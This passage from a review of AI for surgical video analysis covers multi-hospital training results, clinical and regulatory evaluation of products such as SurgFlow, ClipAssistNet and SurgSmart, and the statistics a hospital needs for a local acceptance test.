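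| Elbflorenz | Endoscopic images | Single frames | 7.8 | 13.1 |
| Camma | Not stated | Selected frames | 4.8 | 18.9 |

Eleven of the 29 held-out patients had grade 3. Giving every patient that grade would score about 9, which is higher than two of the three teams scored. Even pooling the data reached only 26.3, which means that the main obstacles were the difficulty of the task and the small training set, not privacy. The swarm baseline used the same network as the pooled one, so its score of 19.0 suggests that keeping the data apart lowered the score by about 7 points.

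The two models with endoscopic pretraining scored below 10 at the held-out hospital, and those pretrained on everyday video scored higher. This difference can't be attributed to the pretraining source, because the endoscopic models took single frames as input while the others took clips. Kirchner and colleagues think the others did better because they used temporal information.

The second part of the challenge tested adapting the joint model to each hospital, using labels from 33 to 80 of that hospital's videos. Several models collapsed and gave nearly every patient the same grade. According to the published text, all the teams improved on their held-out results, but the winning team's F1 was 23.0 on the held-out test and 15.4 after adaptation. Neither the reported improvements nor this lower score measures the effect of adaptation, because the test hospitals were different. Measuring that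 effect would require testing the same model at the same hospital before and after adaptation.

LoRA may offer some protection. ViViT with LoRA averaged 21.5 across the training hospitals, scoring 29.6 at the largest and 12.2 and 22.6 at the smaller two. Models trained separately at each hospital still had the best average, 23.5. The evidence is weak that joint training followed by local adaptation was worth the effort for these hospitals.

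Accuracy alone can hide a collapse to a single answer, since always answering grade 3 would have been right for 38 per cent of the held-out patients. Counting how often the model gives each answer would reveal the collapse without any labels. Subtler harm is harder to detect with a small test set. The three training hospitals had only 9, 10 and 22 test videos, and when the organisers resampled these videos, the ranking of the adapted models changed repeatedly.

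Sending the weights back and forth takes fairly little bandwidth. The total traffic is 2 × K × T × |W|, for K hospitals, T rounds and a model of size |W|. The winning entry moved about 40 gigabytes between three hospitals over 20 rounds. Exchanging only the LoRA weights would cut the traffic per round by more than 98 per cent.

A larger study used real recordings from six centres in Germany and Portugal (TU Dresden, 2026). *Privacy-Preserving Surgical Video Analysis with Swarm Learning* (2026) reports that swarm learning on 397 appendix operations outperformed training at single centres and roughly matched training on pooled data on external validation. It scored about 0.8 for grading what the surgeon saw and 0.6 for predicting the pathologist's grade, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The centres named hardware failure and poor integration with electronic patient records as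 the main barriers to using the system.

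## Clinical evaluation and regulation

A model that scores well on a new hospital's recordings may not help the surgeons or patients there. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, sorted 39 studies of AI for gallbladder surgery by stage of evaluation. Twenty-four reported only internal tests on recorded images or video. Eight tested a model on later cases or at other hospitals, six ran one in an operating room, and one followed a system in routine use. No study showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients.

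Such a benefit would be hard to show because major injuries are rare, at about 0.15 to 0.36 per cent of operations. Suppose software halved a rate of 0.3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need the following number of operations in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 15,600

That is more than 31,000 operations in total. Randomising individual patients is also awkward, because surgeons may apply what they learn from the software to later operations done without it. Mascagni and colleagues, one of whom works for the Strasbourg company Scialytics, recommend randomising hospitals or surgeons instead, which usually takes even more operations. Studies so far have instead used outcomes that are easier to measure, such as whether the software runs or how often surgeons achieve the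 critical view.

### Evaluations during surgery

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) ran a set of models called SurgFlow during three gallbladder removals in Strasbourg. The models ran simultaneously to recognise phases, instruments and anatomy and to assess the critical view of safety. They analysed a second copy of the video signal, and the surgeons did not see the results. The main outcome was the malfunction rate, and no malfunctions occurred. With only three operations, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no malfunctions even if the true rate were 63 per cent per operation.

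The group called the predictions "high-quality" after looking at them but reported no accuracy figures. It had developed the models in Strasbourg too, so the study tested whether the system could run in an operating room, not whether it would work at another hospital. *AI assistance in the operating room a step closer to reality*, the group's later account for BJS Academy, attributes the hardware to a research partnership with Nvidia.

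*ClipAssistNet* has the narrower task of warning the surgeon when the tip of the clip applier is hidden, since a hidden tip may catch something other than the cystic duct or artery being clipped. Aspart, Bolmgren and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 271 recorded operations from Bern and tested it on another 29. They showed that it runs fast enough on a small computer, but tested its accuracy only on recordings.

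At a threshold that catches 95 per cent of frames with a hidden tip, the model gives a false warning in about a third of frames where the tip is visible. Aspart and colleagues found that threshold using the labels of the test videos. They also write that 8 in 10 warnings would be correct for most videos, but they base this on specificity, the share of visible-tip frames that get no warning. The share of correct warnings also depends on how often the tip is hidden. It was hidden in 62.6 per cent of frames in the test videos, so about 82 per cent of warnings would be correct. If a surgeon hid the tip in only 20 per cent of frames, about 41 per cent of the same model's warnings would be correct.

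SurgSmart, which assesses the critical view during surgery, has the most evidence from routine use. *Development, application and evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI)-based platform (SurgSmart)* (2026) describes how the platform was trained and tested on 377 videos from 17 hospitals, then used live in three hospitals from May to October 2024. Critical view scores rose at these hospitals, and 15 of the 18 surgeons improved.

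The abstract mentions no control group, and a reminder alone might have produced the same result. According to UCSF's *Enhancing Surgical Precision with AI*, simply prompting surgeons to confirm the critical view raised adherence from 16 to 70 per cent in an earlier study, although this was difficult to sustain. A trial could separate the model's effect from that of the reminder by giving one group of hospitals the software and another a prompt at the same point in the operation.

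| System | Hospitals | Cases | Main outcome | Pretraining data | Company involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurgFlow | One in Strasbourg | 3 live operations, output hidden | No malfunctions | Not stated | Nvidia supplied hardware and technical support |
| ClipAssistNet | One in Bern | 29 recorded operations | Ranked a hidden-tip frame above a visible-tip one 91 per cent of the time | ImageNet | Authors from Caresyntax, a surgical software company |
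| SurgSmart | Three | Six months of live use by 18 surgeons | Higher critical view scores | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |

Cosma and colleagues also describe two studies that each tested a critical view model live in 40 planned operations. In one, the model's output matched the surgeons' reports in 33 of the 34 operations where they reported achieving the view, and in all six where they did not. A false confirmation was possible only in those six operations, and finding none in six is compatible with a false confirmation rate as high as 39 per cent.

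Some surgeons have operated with a model's output in view. Researchers at Oita University in Japan displayed anatomical landmarks during studies of 10 and 20 gallbladder operations. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes a system for stomach surgery whose overlays the surgeon can turn on and off. In one patient with dense scar tissue, the overlay marked the edge of the colon, which the ordinary monitor did not show clearly. The case shows how such a system might help, but nobody can know whether the surgeon would have injured the colon without it.

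### Review after the operation

Mistakes matter less when software reviews a recording, because a person can check the result before anyone acts on it. EndoDigest finds the moment when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct and extracts a short clip to document the critical view. If the clip is bad, a reviewer can still open the full video. Cosma and colleagues report that the clip was good enough to assess the view in 91 of 100 test videos. In a later study at four centres, this fell to 75 per cent of 144 clips, and the average timing error rose from 63 to 124 seconds.

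The evidence for coaching is stronger. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 18 surgeons from 10 hospitals. AI-supported coaching improved their performance ratings and how often they achieved the critical view. The trial tested a whole coaching programme, so the vision model may account for only part of the improvement. The paper lists the Chengdu company Withai among its affiliations.

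In an experiment on recorded video, surgeons also chose safer places to cut when a model marked an area where cutting endangers the bile duct. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trained the model on 73 gallbladder operations. Its markings raised the share of correct choices from 58 to 90 per cent. Choosing a spot on a screen is easier than finding one while holding the instruments, so the effect in surgery could be smaller.

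### Approved products

Japan has approved several programs that highlight anatomy during an operation. The American examples below use surgical video to steer a camera or to position a three-dimensional model.

| Product and maker | Approval | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka α, Anaut | Japan, April 2024 | Highlights connective tissue |
| SurVis-Hys, Jmees | Japan, August 2024 | Highlights the ureter and bladder during hysterectomy |
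| SurVis-Pel, Jmees | Japan, 2025 | Highlights the ureter, a nerve and two large vessels during removal of pelvic lymph nodes |
| EIRL Surgery LC, from research at Oita University and Fukuoka Institute of Technology | Japan, announced June 2026 | Highlights anatomy during gallbladder removal |
| Maestro with ScoPilot, Moon Surgical | United States, 2025 | Moves the laparoscope to follow an instrument tip |
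| TESSA, Smith+Nephew | United States, July 2026 | Overlays a model made from the patient's scans on video of knee ligament surgery |

The public descriptions come mostly from the companies and give few figures that a hospital would need, such as scores at each test hospital. Anaut (2024) calls Eureka α the first software in Japan to support surgeons' visual recognition in real time. NS Medical Devices, a trade publication, adds that more than 20 Japanese institutions collaborated on it and that it uses a second monitor. Jmees (2024) reports that doctors recognised organs with significantly higher sensitivity when they used SurVis-Hys. The source for EIRL Surgery LC's approval is a reposted press release, Washinmura's *AI-Powered Endoscopic Surgical Support System 'EIRL Surgery LC' Receives Regulatory Approval* (2026). Becker's Spine Review's *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy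 platform* describes TESSA's function and planned launch.

None of these descriptions covers pretraining in much detail. The project summary *骨盤内腫瘍の内視鏡外科手術における術中リアルタイムAIナビゲーションの開発・事業化* (May 2025), from the Japanese research agency AMED, comes closest. It traces the SurVis models to a database of surgical video from across Japan but does not distinguish pretraining video from labelled video.

Regulators can approve surgical software without approving the camera that supplies its video. According to the package insert for SurVis-Hys, PMDA's *内視鏡手術支援プログラム SurVis-Hys* (2024), the approval covers only the program, which hospitals install on ordinary computers and connect to a separate endoscope system. The insert for the newer SurVis-Pel, PMDA's *内視鏡手術支援プログラム SurVis-Pel* (2025), describes the same arrangement. Two hospitals could therefore run the same approved program on quite different video.

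According to AMED's January 2026 summary, *鏡視下子宮全摘術における手術支援プログラムのアップデートと米国展開に関する研究*, Jmees is collecting American hysterectomy videos and plans to build a model adapted to the United States before it applies for approval there. The company does not seem to assume that its model will transfer abroad, though its reasons could be regulatory as well as technical. Either way, a hospital outside Japan has good reason to ask for results from its own country.

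According to a digest by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, Moon Surgical's independent test videos for ScoPilot included instrument brands absent from training, and detection met the specification. This is directly relevant to a hospital with different instruments, but the digest does not give the scores or the names of the hospitals.

### Planned changes under US rules

A manufacturer that wants to change a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. The exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in advance and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The FDA cleared a version of Moon Surgical's Maestro System in March 2025, and in a later letter it also cleared a change plan for the system (FDA, 2025). According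 to that letter, Moon Surgical does not need to submit a new notification for a change that is consistent with the plan. *FDA approves AI advancements in Moon Surgical's Maestro system* (Medical Device Developments) describes the plan as a way to develop, test and release new versions of ScoPilot.

The FDA's guidance on these plans has been final since December 2024. It recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining a model on video from a new camera.
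2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the score a new version must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another.

The guidance allows both changes made to every device and changes that differ between hospitals. A manufacturer could therefore plan to adapt a model to each site, as in the adaptation experiments, if it can show in advance how it will test the adapted model. But a year after purchase, a hospital may be using a different version from the one it tested beforehand.

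These plans are still fairly uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 authorisations of AI devices of all kinds in that quarter, of which 12 mention a change plan.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer that plans to replace the pretrained weights should describe how it will train and test the new version, but the guidance does not specify which hospitals the pretraining video should come from. An FDA draft from January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle recommends that manufacturers who use a pretrained model identify the dataset it was trained on. Both documents contain recommendations, and neither gives hospitals the right to see the information manufacturers provide.

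### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. These include AI in medical devices that need third-party assessment before sale, which covers most software meant to guide surgical decisions. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. As far as that purpose requires, they must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The manufacturer must record where the data came from and check them for gaps and biases.

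For a surgical model, the setting in Article 10 could reasonably include the cameras, the instruments and local surgical technique. A model trained only on gastric bypasses from Strasbourg would be hard to defend under this rule if the manufacturer sold it to a hospital in Bern. However, Article 10 does not require a test at every hospital that buys the system, and it sets no limit on how far the model's score may drop.

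The article probably covers pretraining, although it doesn't mention it. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and this includes data used for self-supervised pretraining, whether or not it is labelled. The Act also allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements, so pretraining video from elsewhere would be acceptable alongside suitable labelled video. It is less clear how much a manufacturer must find out about downloaded weights, especially if they were trained on millions of unsorted web frames.

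The requirement does not yet apply to surgical software. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, it applies to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed removing medical devices from the group to which these rules apply directly. A hospital that signs a multi-year contract should check which version is in force. Existing European medical device law applies in the meantime, and Cosma and colleagues expect some anatomy recognition systems to fall under both sets of rules.

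### A local acceptance test

A hospital cannot tell from either set of rules how well a model will work on its own operations. It can estimate this by running the model on local videos and comparing the output with its experts' labels, but a test of a practical size leaves a good deal of uncertainty.

Suppose a phase recognition model's accuracy varies between videos with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly the spread that Lavanchy and colleagues found for F1 on gastric bypass. With 30 videos, the 95 per cent margin of error for the mean is:

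1.96 × 10 / √30 ≈ 3.6 points

If the measured mean is 80, the true mean is probably between about 76 and 84. That may be precise enough to reject a poor model, but it is less useful for checking a manufacturer's claim. If the manufacturer measured a mean of 85 on 30 of its own videos with the same spread, the difference between the two means has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 5-point drop is near the limit of what chance could explain.

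Rare errors need many more cases. If the true rate of a dangerous error is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no dangerous error occurs in 30 operations, p, the upper limit on the error rate, is 9.5 per cent. The system could still make a dangerous error in one of every ten or eleven operations. If one error occurs in the 30, the limit rises to about 15 per cent.

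| Operations tested | Margin of error for mean accuracy, in points | Highest plausible error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.1 | 1.0% |

The sample size in this calculation is the number of operations, so using thousands of frames from the same 30 patients does not make the test any larger. The 30 operations may also carry less information than 30 independent ones if they come from a few surgeons with distinct habits. For example, if three surgeons each do ten operations, and the correlation between the scores of one surgeon's operations is 0.2, the 30 videos carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 11 independent ones. The margin of error then grows from 3.6 to 6 points.

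For the critical view, the hospital also has to count the operations in which the surgeon did not achieve the view, because only these can produce a false confirmation. If surgeons achieve the view at the audited rates of 9 to 16 per cent, 30 local videos might include about 26 without it and only three to five with it. The hospital would learn something about false confirmations from such a test, but almost nothing about how often the system recognises a good view.

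The choice of videos matters as much as their number. Cosma and colleagues recommend including every eligible operation in sequence, keeping the model and its threshold fixed, and reporting failed recordings. A hospital that picks its clearest videos will leave out the inflamed and bleeding cases in which surgeons most need help. The hospital's experts should grade the videos before seeing the model's output.

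### What a hospital should ask for and do

Some of the advice below is based on experiments with surgical video. The rest is general practice for medical software and has barely been tested in surgical studies.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ask which hospitals and operations supplied the pretraining video, and how much | Surgical evidence that these affect scores, but little on how they affect the drop at a new hospital |
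| Ask which hospitals, cameras and labelling rules lie behind the labelled video | Surgical evidence |
| Ask for results at each hospital, with the number of operations | Surgical evidence |
| Test the model on local video | Surgical evidence that scores fall at new hospitals; general statistics for the size of the test |
| Run a silent trial | General practice, shown to be feasible in surgery |
| Check again after a change of camera or instruments | Surgical evidence for the risk; general practice for the method |
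| Require notice of software updates | General practice |
| Agree on a rule for switching the system off | General practice |

When a hospital asks how a model was pretrained, the manufacturer may answer "ImageNet" or "a large surgical dataset", but neither answer is much evidence of how well the model will transfer. ImageNet's everyday photographs don't show how surgeons in different countries operate, and the labelled surgical video may still come from one place. Paracchini and colleagues, who include an author from the surgical software company SURGAR, nevertheless suggest that studies using ImageNet are less exposed to single-hospital bias because its pictures come from around the world. The hospital should also ask whether the pretraining data included any of the test videos.

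Separate results for each hospital are more useful to a buyer than a long list of contributing hospitals. The most relevant result comes from a hospital that supplied no labels and uses equipment similar to the buyer's.

In a silent trial, such as SurgFlow's, the software analyses live operations but nobody in the operating room sees the output. The hospital can use the same operations for its acceptance test and to record delays, missing frames and crashes, which stored video won't reveal. A silent trial can't show how surgeons will react to the output. They might trust a wrong answer or start to ignore frequent alarms, so the next step should be a small, supervised trial with the display on.

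After that, the hospital can monitor the number of alerts per operation, the model's confidence, how often it gives no answer, and how often surgeons override it, all without new labels. A sudden change in any of these after a new camera arrives is a reason to investigate. A steady alert rate is only weak evidence that the model still works well, because a model can raise the same number of alerts at the wrong moments. New recording systems and forceps both reduced performance in the experiments by Kitaguchi and colleagues, so it is safer to return to silent mode after such a change and grade a new set of operations. The same applies to a software update, including one the FDA has allowed in advance.

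The hospital should write the rule for switching the system off before the first live case, while nobody yet depends on it. A stricter rule stops a bad system sooner but also sometimes stops a good one. The table gives the chance that each rule stops the system within 30 operations.

| True rate of dangerous errors | Stop at the first error | Stop at the second error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 4% |
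| 10% | 96% | 82% |

If software might confirm the wrong anatomy just before a cut, it seems reasonable for a hospital to suspend its use after the first error, even if some suspensions prove unnecessary, because the surgeon can go on operating without it. The hospital can hide the display and leave the software running silently while it reviews the case. If the software only selects clips for later review, the hospital could reasonably wait for a pattern of errors before suspending it.
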